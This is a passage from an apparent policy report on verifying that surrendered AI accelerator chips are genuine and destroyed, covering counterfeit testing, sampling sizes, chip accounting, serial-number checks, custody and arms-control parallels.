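The standard bases the amount of testing on risk. As Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, explains, the user scores the supplier, the part and the product it will go into, then adjusts the total for matters such as earlier reports of fakes. The result is one of five levels, from very low to critical. For moderate risk, a sample plan for complex chips includes:

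- a visual check of the whole lot and a closer look at a sample
- tests for remarking, resurfacing and wrong dimensions
- XRF of the contacts and other materials
- a two-dimensional X-ray
- an electrical test at room temperature
- opening some of the packages

Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, describes a way to measure how thorough a test plan is. The standard lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, such as damaged contacts, faint traces of old lettering or missing wires. The laboratory estimates how likely its tests are to detect each defect relevant to the type of part, then averages the estimates. The target average for moderate risk is 65%.

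The share of fakes that the plan catches depends on how many defects each fake has, so it can differ from 65%. Suppose a fake has three defects, and the tests have a 65% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that the laboratory misses all three is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 4%. A better fake with only one defect would escape 35% of the time. The standard also requires laboratories to list any defects that their tests cover poorly or not at all, which could help a forger who obtained the list.

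PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist from an organization that accredits laboratories, summarizes how testers reach a verdict. They begin with the cheapest effective tests and can stop testing the lot once they find a single suspect part. One finding may be conclusive, such as a completely different die or no die in the package, but when there are only weaker findings, even several may be inconclusive, and the laboratory has to consider whether they indicate poor quality rather than fraud.

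A receiving body could borrow much of this, but it would have to change the risk score. The score includes the harm that would follow if the product failed, which doesn't matter for a chip that is about to be shredded. The receiving body would instead have to consider the harm a holder could do with the chip it kept.

The existing methods also do not fully cover accelerators. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) notes that some kinds of parts would need additional criteria. In 2022, Azarian listed a method for whole assemblies as still under development. Such assemblies would include a module with its board.

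### How often laboratories get it wrong

The best way to measure a laboratory's accuracy is to send it parts of known origin. Foster (2022), of the Defense Logistics Agency, describes several exercises in which different laboratories tested the same components. Typical error rates exceeded 10%, and the highest was 64%. Some laboratories were much better than others at detecting counterfeits, and those that lost more staff were less accurate. Results improved from year to year after the organizers gave each laboratory detailed feedback.

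Foster's summary combines false alarms with missed fakes and does not give the number of laboratories or parts, but its figures are high enough to matter. If a laboratory wrongly rejected 10% of genuine units, a company that honestly surrendered 10,000 H100s would face 1,000 false accusations. Sending each rejected unit to a second laboratory with the same error rate would reduce that to 100 if the two made independent errors, but both might well misjudge the same unfamiliar repair.

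The University of Maryland's Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering ran a blind study of counterfeit detection with SMT between 2019 and 2020. Richman (2022) reports that laboratories using the AS6171 standard received authentic, remarked and cloned parts under five part numbers. They could detect both the remarked and the cloned parts if they followed the standard, though they differed substantially in the defects they reported. Visual inspection was particularly effective, as it was for the parts GAO bought.

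*Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods* (Richman, Azarian and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the project, is less reassuring about good copies. It describes its results as the first quantitative data on individual counterfeit tests. Two of the cloned parts had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected. Cloning an H100 is implausible, but a state with its own laboratory could improve a remarked A100 by testing each version and correcting defects until it found none.

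None of these studies included an AI accelerator. A receiving body could run its own exercise before the first delivery by sending each laboratory some genuine H100s, some repaired ones and a few decoys. It could then keep slipping known units into routine work to catch any drop in a laboratory's accuracy early.

### Reference samples

PJLA's checklist requires a laboratory to state whether it compared a part with an authentic sample, the published specifications, both, or other parts from the same lot. Comparison within the lot is the weakest choice for a surrender, because a holder could make all its decoys alike. Published specifications do not show every capacitor or the texture of an engraved marking. Inspectors therefore need reference chips that they know to be genuine.

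The holder should not supply the genuine chips used for comparison. NVIDIA could provide new or returned units from its own stock, or the receiving body could buy some from authorized dealers before the surrender begins. The receiving body should confirm that each unit attests correctly and performs at full speed, then photograph and X-ray them all and open a few.

Inspectors would need more than one sample of each model, because manufacturers change components during production. A unit with a different brand of capacitor could be a genuine early version. Memory suppliers vary too. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found SK hynix memory in the B200, while its *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a stack made by Micron. NVIDIA would have to tell inspectors which combinations it had shipped. It could also supply samples of legitimate repairs, so that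 inspectors did not mistake repairs for tampering.

### X-raying an accelerator

Inspectors can start by counting the compute dies and memory stacks. An 80-gigabyte H100 should have one compute die and five working memory stacks. Its package has room for six stacks, so inspectors may see a sixth block that adds no memory, and they need a reference image to know what belongs there. The 80-gigabyte A100 also has one compute die and five working stacks, so a correct count does not prove that a unit is an H100. The B200 has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, according to TechInsights.

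The number of memory dies in each stack also matters. TechInsights found eight per stack in the B200, but 12 in the Micron stack for the B300. Each of those 12 holds 24 gigabits, for a total of 36 gigabytes. A stack with only eight such dies would hold 24 gigabytes and might look the same from above.

A flat X-ray image overlays everything in the package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Enhancing High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Reliability With 3D X-ray Inspection* explains that two-dimensional images cannot fully show the inside of a memory stack. Computed tomography can, by combining images from many angles into a three-dimensional one. Excillum's *Metrology for hybrid bonds, microbumps and TSVs in advanced packaging* describes a scan of an eight-layer stack from an older NVIDIA GPU, the GV100. Excillum makes X-ray sources, so it has a commercial interest in good results, but counting layers is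 much less demanding than finding tiny defects, which is what such equipment is built to do.

X-rays also have trouble separating materials of similar density, as Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging* points out. This is a problem in an accelerator, where the dies and usually much of the interposer are silicon. Metal shows up better, so inspectors could look for the thousands of tiny metal connections between the layers of a memory stack, which a blank piece of silicon would lack. However, a stack that had failed electrically could still look perfect in an X-ray.

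### Looking for reworked solder

To replace an H100's package with a dead one, a holder would have to melt and remake the solder joints between the package and the board. X-ray images can show merged joints, uneven solder balls and unusual gaps. Inspectors can also use a microscope to look for heat damage, soldering residue and small components knocked out of place.

XRF may provide further evidence. When SMT used it on parts that GAO had bought, it found contacts with no lead in parts that should have contained at least 3%. On an accelerator, inspectors would more likely look for lead that should not be there, because most electronics factories have stopped using leaded solder on boards, but some repairers still prefer it for its lower melting point. XRF can test only solder that its X-rays can reach, so staff might have to lift the package first. A holder could evade the test by using the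 same alloy as the factory.

Reworked solder proves only that someone removed or repaired the package, and many honest holders could have repaired units. Inspectors would need the repair record or an earlier ECID reading to tell a repair from a substitution.

### Examining the die

Opening the package of an ordinary component usually exposes the circuit side of the die. An H100's die is mounted face down, so removing the heat sink reveals only its back. An inspector can then measure the die, or discover that it is just a piece of plastic. But size is a poor way to tell an H100 from an A100, because NVIDIA gives their die areas as 814 and 826 square millimeters, a difference of 1.5%. If both dies were square, their sides would differ by about 0.2 millimeters.

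The layout is much better evidence. An H100's die has 144 streaming multiprocessors and an A100's has 128, counting those NVIDIA has switched off. These repeated blocks form a visible pattern. Silicon is fairly transparent to near-infrared light, so an infrared microscope may be able to photograph the pattern through the back of the die, perhaps after a technician has thinned it. Otherwise the laboratory can cut or grind the die free and photograph the circuit side. Inspectors only have to compare the large blocks with those of a reference sample, not trace 80 billion transistors.

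A forger can polish the name off a chip and engrave another, as with the fake RTX 4090s, but cannot rearrange the blocks in a finished die. Matching the block layout to a known design therefore identifies the die's design, but it would not distinguish an H100 from an H800, because their dies look alike.

A matching layout is also weak evidence of a chip's condition, because factory rejects and chips that failed in use have the same layout as working ones.

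### Time and cost per unit

Equipment makers report that an X-ray scan can take a few minutes or less. Comet's *High-Resolution 3D X-ray Inspection for Advanced Packaging* reports a 30-second three-dimensional scan of a memory stack that was clear enough to show missing connections. Sigray (2024) advertises a machine that examines one spot in two to three minutes at a resolution of half a micrometer, about a hundredth of the width of a hair.

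If staff spent three minutes on each of 10 spots per H100, examining a delivery of 10,000 would take 5,000 hours. Ten machines running day and night could finish in three weeks, not counting loading time. Inspectors who only wanted to count stacks and layers could work faster at lower resolution. These estimates rely on sellers' figures for small samples or selected spots, and a whole module with its metal parts could take longer.

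Published prices are even less helpful. *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*, a page from the commercial laboratory NTS, puts the cost of screening a typical lot of fewer than 200 components at $800 to $2,000. The higher figure applies when the laboratory has to destroy parts to find the fault. Nobody seems to have published a price for opening and examining an accelerator, which is larger and more complicated than the components covered by NTS's estimate.

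If inspecting one H100 cost $2,000, as much as inspecting an entire lot of ordinary components, inspecting 10,000 would cost $20 million, or about 6.5% of their value at the mid-2025 price. That would be expensive, but each undetected decoy lets the holder keep a chip worth 15 times the cost of one inspection. The receiving body could spend less by giving every unit the electrical and visual tests and sending only some of them to the laboratory.

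### Why opening a chip does not identify it

The receiving body will destroy every unit anyway, so it can open any of them, including those that gave doubtful results, and the holder cannot object that the test has ruined a valuable chip. How many it should open is a question of sampling.

However, opening a unit can't show whether it is the one on the register. The factory prints every H100 die from the same set of patterns, so the dies look alike in photographs.

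To identify an individual die, the laboratory would need a feature that differs between copies. It could try to find the eFuses that store the ECID and see which ones the factory had blown, but NVIDIA would have to explain where they were and how to read them. That could be worth the effort for a chip that no longer works and so cannot report its ECID. The laboratory could also compare fine surface details with photographs taken before the chip left the factory. Richman reports that such machine-vision methods accurately identified parts that the researchers had registered in advance, though the methods need more development. Like electronic fingerprints, they could not identify an H100 that nobody had recorded beforehand.

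## Sampling, matching against production records, and custody until destruction

A receiving body has to combine these checks because none of them alone establishes a chip's model, identity and condition. Harack and colleagues write that all verification tools are imperfect, so inspectors often need combinations that make up for each tool's weaknesses.

### One intake sequence

Staff must run the electrical tests before they open a chip, and can't finish looking for duplicates until they have measured the whole delivery. Within those limits, the cheapest checks should come first. The sequence below is inferred from how the checks work, because there appears to be no published trial of one.

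| Step | Which units | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Every unit | Compare the holder's list with the maker's records, and test the chips in the data center if possible |
| Arrival | Every unit | Check the transport seals, open the servers, count the accelerators, photograph each one and attach the receiving body's own tag |
| Identity | Every unit | Read the label and, if the unit starts, the numbers stored in the board and die, then send a new challenge |
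| Performance | Every unit that starts | Measure speed, memory, links and power |
| Laboratory | Every dead or doubtful unit, and a random sample of the rest | X-ray the unit, open the package and examine the die |
| Reconciliation | The whole delivery | Search for repeated identifiers and settle every mismatch |
| Destruction | Every unit | Check the seals, read the identity again and destroy the unit |

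Only the laboratory work relies on sampling. The receiving body could run the electrical tests on every chip, even if there were a million. If each server tests eight chips an hour, 200 servers could test a million in 26 days.

A unit that signs a new challenge and computes at an H100's speed almost certainly contains a working die of the right class. A laboratory with different staff and equipment should still open some of these units, mainly to check the test benches. If a bribed technician altered the bench software so that decoys passed, the test results would look normal, but the laboratory would find the wrong die when it opened a decoy.

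### How many units to open

The sample size depends on three numbers, C, f and s. The confidence, C, is the chance of finding at least one fake if a share f of the delivery is fake. The sensitivity, s, is the chance that the laboratory recognizes a fake when it examines one.

A unit chosen at random has a probability of f × s of being a fake that the laboratory recognizes. The chance that n units in a row reveal nothing is therefore (1 − fs)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

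n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − fs)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 1% of the units are fake and the test is perfect, n for 95% confidence is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the laboratory needs to open 299 units. If it recognizes only 80% of fakes, it needs to open 373. The table gives sample sizes for other shares of fakes, also at 95% confidence.

| Share of fakes | Fakes in a delivery of a million | Sample with a perfect test | Sample at 80% sensitivity |
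|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 37,446 |

The formula assumes that the delivery is much larger than the sample. In a delivery of 10,000 H100s, a laboratory with a perfect test would have to open 294 units to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake if 100 were fake. It would have to open about 2,600 if ten were fake, and 9,500 if only one was.

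A clean sample of 299 means that a delivery with at least 1% fakes would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the delivery is 95% likely to be genuine. A holder that knows the sample size can cheat on a smaller scale. If it hid 20 decoys among 10,000 units, there would be a better than even chance that the sample included none of them, and the 20 real chips it kept would be worth about $620,000.

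The 80% figure also assumes that the laboratory has a separate chance of recognizing each fake. If all the decoys share a design that the test can't detect, opening more units will not help, and the laboratory would need a different test.

### Why percentages mislead

If 1% of a million surrendered H100s are fake, holders have kept 10,000 working chips, worth about $310 million. At best, those chips could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit in a little over a day.

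The receiving body should therefore decide how many retained chips it can tolerate, then calculate what share of the delivery that number represents and how many units to sample. If the limit is 1,000 chips, that is 10% of a delivery of 10,000, and a sample of 29 units is enough. For a delivery of a million, it is 0.1%, and the sample needs 2,995 units.

Sampling becomes impractical when the limit is very low, such as the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 16 fakes among a million units, a laboratory with a perfect test would have to open about 171,000. At $2,000 each, that would cost $342 million to guard against losing $500,000 worth of chips. A program with such a low limit would have to rely on the tests that staff run on every unit.

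### Choosing units after delivery

The formula works only if every unit has the same chance of selection and the holder cannot predict the choice. L-3's supplier broke this rule when it itself picked the memory chips for testing.

Staff should tag every unit and close the list before anyone draws the sample. From then on the holder should have no access to the delivery. If the holder does not trust the receiving body to choose fairly, each side can seal a secret number in an envelope. They then open the envelopes together, and a public program uses the sum of the numbers to select the units. Neither side can control the result as long as it can't see the other's number before sealing its own.

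Staff also have to select individual units rather than boxes. Suppose 10,000 units arrive in 100 boxes of 100, and one box contains nothing but decoys. If staff pick three boxes at random and examine all 300 units, they have a 3% chance of finding any decoys. If they pick 300 units at random from the whole delivery, the chance is about 95% for the same amount of laboratory work.

### What follows from one fake

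Laboratories sometimes flag genuine chips, so a second laboratory should examine a suspect chip before anyone accuses the holder, and staff should ask for repair records.

If the second laboratory confirms the fake, the receiving body still does not know how many others there are. When a sample of 299 chips from a delivery of 10,000 contains one fake, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of fakes in the delivery runs from one to about 185. The holder should therefore not be able to settle the matter by replacing one unit.

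The receiving body should immediately stop destroying anything from that holder, including units that have passed, because they are now evidence. It then has to find out how the fake passed the earlier tests. If one test was flawed, staff can correct it and repeat it on every unit. If someone tampered with a test bench, staff also have to retest any surviving units from other holders that were tested on it. In the meantime, the laboratory can open more units from the delivery, and inspectors can visit the holder's other sites.

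The parties should write these rules before the first delivery, because a holder that has just failed a test has a strong incentive to argue that the sample was unfair or that one fake was a clerical error.

### The account of missing chips

Authentication tells the receiving body what it has received. To estimate what it has not received, it has to subtract from production:

missing = produced − authenticated and destroyed − documented as lost or scrapped − held under monitoring

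Nuclear inspectors keep a similar balance and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The next table uses invented numbers for one model of accelerator.

| Entry | Units | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | 5,000 either way |
| Authenticated and destroyed | 620,000 | Up to 620 undetected fakes |
| Documented as lost or scrapped | 30,000 | 3,000 either way |
| Held under monitoring | 335,000 | 1,000 either way |
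| Missing | 15,000 | Between 6,000 and 24,620 |

The lower limit assumes that the factory made 5,000 fewer chips than its records show, that the two deductions that could be wrong in either direction were too low, and that there were no fakes. The upper limit assumes the opposite. Treating the errors in the other three entries as independent would give a narrower range, about 5,900 either way. That would be reasonable for honest mistakes, but a cheating holder produces errors that all go in the same direction, so the wider range is safer.

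An error of half a percent in the production figure is 5,000 chips, a third of the number missing. The size of the laboratory sample also affects the result. The limit of 620 fakes comes from testing 2,995 units and finding no fakes, which makes a share of fakes above 0.1% unlikely. If the laboratory tested only 299 units and found none, the program could not rule out 6,200 fakes, and the upper limit on missing chips would rise to 30,200.

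The entry for lost and scrapped chips is the easiest to abuse, because it relies on paperwork. A holder could claim that 500 H100s burned in a warehouse fire or went to a recycler before the law took effect. If no insurer, warranty record or other independent evidence supports the claim, the receiving body should count those chips as missing.

Staff should subtract lists of individual chips rather than totals. If a clerk records 500 destroyed chips twice, subtracting totals makes the number of missing chips 500 too low. With lists, the duplicate entries change nothing, and investigators can use the serial numbers left at the end to identify the missing chips and their first buyers. This works only if the production list is complete and unaltered.

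All the entries also need the same cutoff date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, or about 10% a month.

### What the global figures count

Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million chips includes 15.7 million with a traced owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the other 4.5 million into 1.12 million with Chinese owners and 3.36 million with a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

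These figures almost certainly measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports ownership in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

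The Chinese figure is the best evidence. In Epoch AI's table of quarterly sales, the rows for Huawei's chips and NVIDIA's China-market models add up to about 3 million chips but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents, which is very close to Koopmanschap and Barten's 1.12 million. Confusing the two units is an easy mistake because the world totals are similar, at about 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents through late 2025.

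A receiving body that confused H100-equivalents with physical chips would plan to test the wrong number of chips. If Chinese owners surrendered 1.12 million H100-equivalents, it would have to test about 3 million chips. In the same table, an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.5, so a shortfall of 1,000 H100-equivalents could be 400 missing B200s or about 6,700 missing H20s.

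Epoch AI also did not trace individual chips to their owners. Its *Methodology* describes dividing estimates of total sales among companies, using analysts' estimates, company statements and financial reports. Those sources can disagree widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 NVIDIA chips in 2024, but Meta had said that January that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it did. The difference of 116,000 chips, for one company in one year, is far larger than the number missing in the invented example.

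Other limits matter for a surrender as well:

- Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.
- Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. Its estimates start in 2022 for NVIDIA, but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei.
- Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.
- The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024.

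The smuggled chips are probably still in the world total, under the wrong owner, because NVIDIA sold them to somebody.

Many chips that companies have bought are also not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running. The rest would have been on their way to data centers or waiting for installation. Inspectors who visited only working data centers would miss them. Working data centers are also hard to list. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the facilities that Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total.

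These estimates can help a program plan how many test benches it needs, but they can't be the starting figure in the accounting, which has to come from the factories' and sellers' own records.

If the accounting shows that chips are missing, how easily they can be found depends on how the holder has spread them out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a facility with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment if nobody has tried to hide it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. A 1% shortfall in a million chips is 10,000 chips, which could fill one visible building or a hundred such containers.

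### Duplicate and impossible serial numbers

Comparing serial numbers takes almost no effort, and staff can begin as soon as holders file their lists. They should search for duplicates within each delivery, across all holders and among the chips already destroyed.

If a serial number appears twice, at least one unit has the wrong number. The holder that reported it second may be innocent, because another company may have copied the number from that holder's H100 and delivered the decoy first. Staff have to keep both units and compare their ECIDs or device certificates. If they have already shredded the first, they can still compare the second with the record they made when the first arrived.

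Other numbers are impossible or contradict the maker's records:

- NVIDIA never issued the number, or issued it for another model.
- The build date that the unit reports is earlier than the start of that model's production.
- The ECID gives a position beyond the edge of the wafer, or a die that failed its factory test.
- NVIDIA's warranty records show that it took the unit back and replaced it.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a typing error or an unreported repair. One or two in a delivery of 10,000 would mean little, but 200 from the same warehouse would justify a closer look at everything stored there.

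A holder could try to avoid duplicates by inventing numbers. Thirteen digits allow 10 trillion combinations, and Epoch AI's table adds up to about 4.3 million H100s and H200s. If NVIDIA had assigned numbers at random, an invented one would have about one chance in 2 million of being real. The numbers probably follow a pattern, so a forger could start from a genuine one and count upward. But those numbers belong to other customers' chips, so a duplicate will appear if the real owner also has to declare its chips. Even if the owner doesn't have to declare them, NVIDIA's sales records may show the mismatch.

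A forger is much safer stealing the number of a chip that nobody will ever declare, such as a smuggled H100 or one in a country outside the agreement, because the number would not be declared twice. The seller's records could still show that the chip with that number went to somebody else.

### Between the test bench and the shredder

A holder that cannot get fakes past the tests may try to recover its chips afterwards. Suppose staff finish testing a pallet of 500 H100s on Friday, but the shredder is not free until Monday. Over the weekend, a guard lets in a truck carrying 500 scrapped modules with copied labels and tags, and the driver swaps them for the tested chips. On Monday the operator counts 500 units, scans the labels and shreds them. The 500 H100s are then recorded as destroyed, but the holder has recovered them, and they are worth $15.5 million.

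The simplest protection is to shorten the wait before destruction. Some waiting is unavoidable because of the search for duplicates, but the receiving body can keep the storeroom, laboratory and shredder in one building. It should never return a tested unit to the holder for storage.

Seals reveal whether someone has opened a container, but they do not keep anyone out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors of governance hardware in general should aim to detect tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, rather than try to make it impossible. A numbered plastic seal is weak evidence, because a forger can make another with the same number. A better seal contains reflective flakes that settle in a random pattern in clear resin. Staff photograph the pattern when they apply the seal and compare it when they return. If the seal is broken or altered, they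 have to test the contents again, not just make a note of it.

Cameras cover the time between checks. They need overlapping views and backup power, and the receiving body and the other parties should each keep a copy of the recording. If the recording has a ten-minute gap, staff should treat every unit in the room as untested.

Under two-party control, the storeroom has two locks and different organizations hold the keys, so nobody can reach the chips alone. In a treaty, these organizations could be the receiving body and a rival of the state that surrendered the chips. In a domestic program, an outside auditor could hold the second key. The arrangement fails if both keyholders take bribes, so managers should change who is paired together often and without notice. The "friendly" auditor alleged in the Supermicro case is a good reason not to let the holder of the chips choose who keeps the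 second key.

The last safeguard is to read each unit's identity again at the shredder. An operator plugs the unit into a test bench beside the shredder, sends it a new challenge, and compares its device identifier with the intake record. If the identifier matches, the operator puts the unit straight into the shredder, in view of a camera and both parties. The scrapped modules in the weekend example would fail this check because they could not answer the challenge. A decoy with a transmitter might relay the challenge to the stolen H100, so the bench needs the same shielding as the first test.

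If this took five minutes per eight-unit server, one bench could process 10,000 units in 104 hours, and four benches could do so in 26. That is a short time to spend checking a delivery worth $310 million.

Dead units and those the laboratory has opened cannot respond to a challenge. Staff should shred them as soon as laboratory work and reconciliation are complete. Until then, staff have to rely on seals, photographs and the receiving body's own tags. They should also keep some opened dies from each delivery and all test records, in case investigators later find a chip recorded as destroyed.

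### What arms control offers

Governments have tracked dangerous objects under treaties before. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, required a unique identifier on each missile and heavy bomber it covered. This was a non-repeating production number, which the inspected country applied with its own technology. The two governments exchanged databases of their forces and notified each other of changes, such as moving or eliminating a missile. Inspectors could check the numbers on site against these records, in up to 18 inspections a year.

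An identifier that the inspected country applies itself is no harder to forge than a label on an accelerator. Such identifiers were still useful because a false entry also had to agree with earlier notifications and with what inspectors found on short-notice visits. A chip register could work the same way if holders had to report every move and repair as it happened, instead of filing one list before the surrender.

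The comparison with New START fails because AI chips are much smaller and more numerous than missiles and bombers. The treaty allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and hiding or replacing one is a major operation. A single company may own far more than 700 accelerators, and a person can carry one in a bag. The treaty also depended on continued cooperation. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

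Warhead dismantlement exercises are more like a surrender of chips, because they follow an object until it is destroyed. In 2009, British and Norwegian teams practiced inspecting the dismantlement of a mock nuclear weapon in Norway. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Such inspectors are not allowed to see the weapon's design, so they have to follow sealed containers from room to room. They also use radiation detectors behind an "information barrier", which shows only whether the object passed the test.

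Chip inspectors would have a great advantage over warhead inspectors because they could open any unit and photograph everything inside. NVIDIA might want the photographs kept confidential, but images of an H100 would not reveal how to build a nuclear weapon. A receiving body could therefore rely more on its own tests and less on custody than warhead inspectors do.

Warhead inspectors have good reason to start custody when a warhead comes off a deployed missile. It is probably real, because a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. Chip inspectors could likewise start custody in a working data center. They could watch the accelerators run a demanding job, record their identities, and seal them in containers as technicians removed them from the servers. To substitute other chips, the holder would then have to swap them in front of the inspectors or break a seal in transit. Chips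 that were already in a warehouse or broken would lack this evidence, so the receiving body should send a larger share of them to the laboratory.
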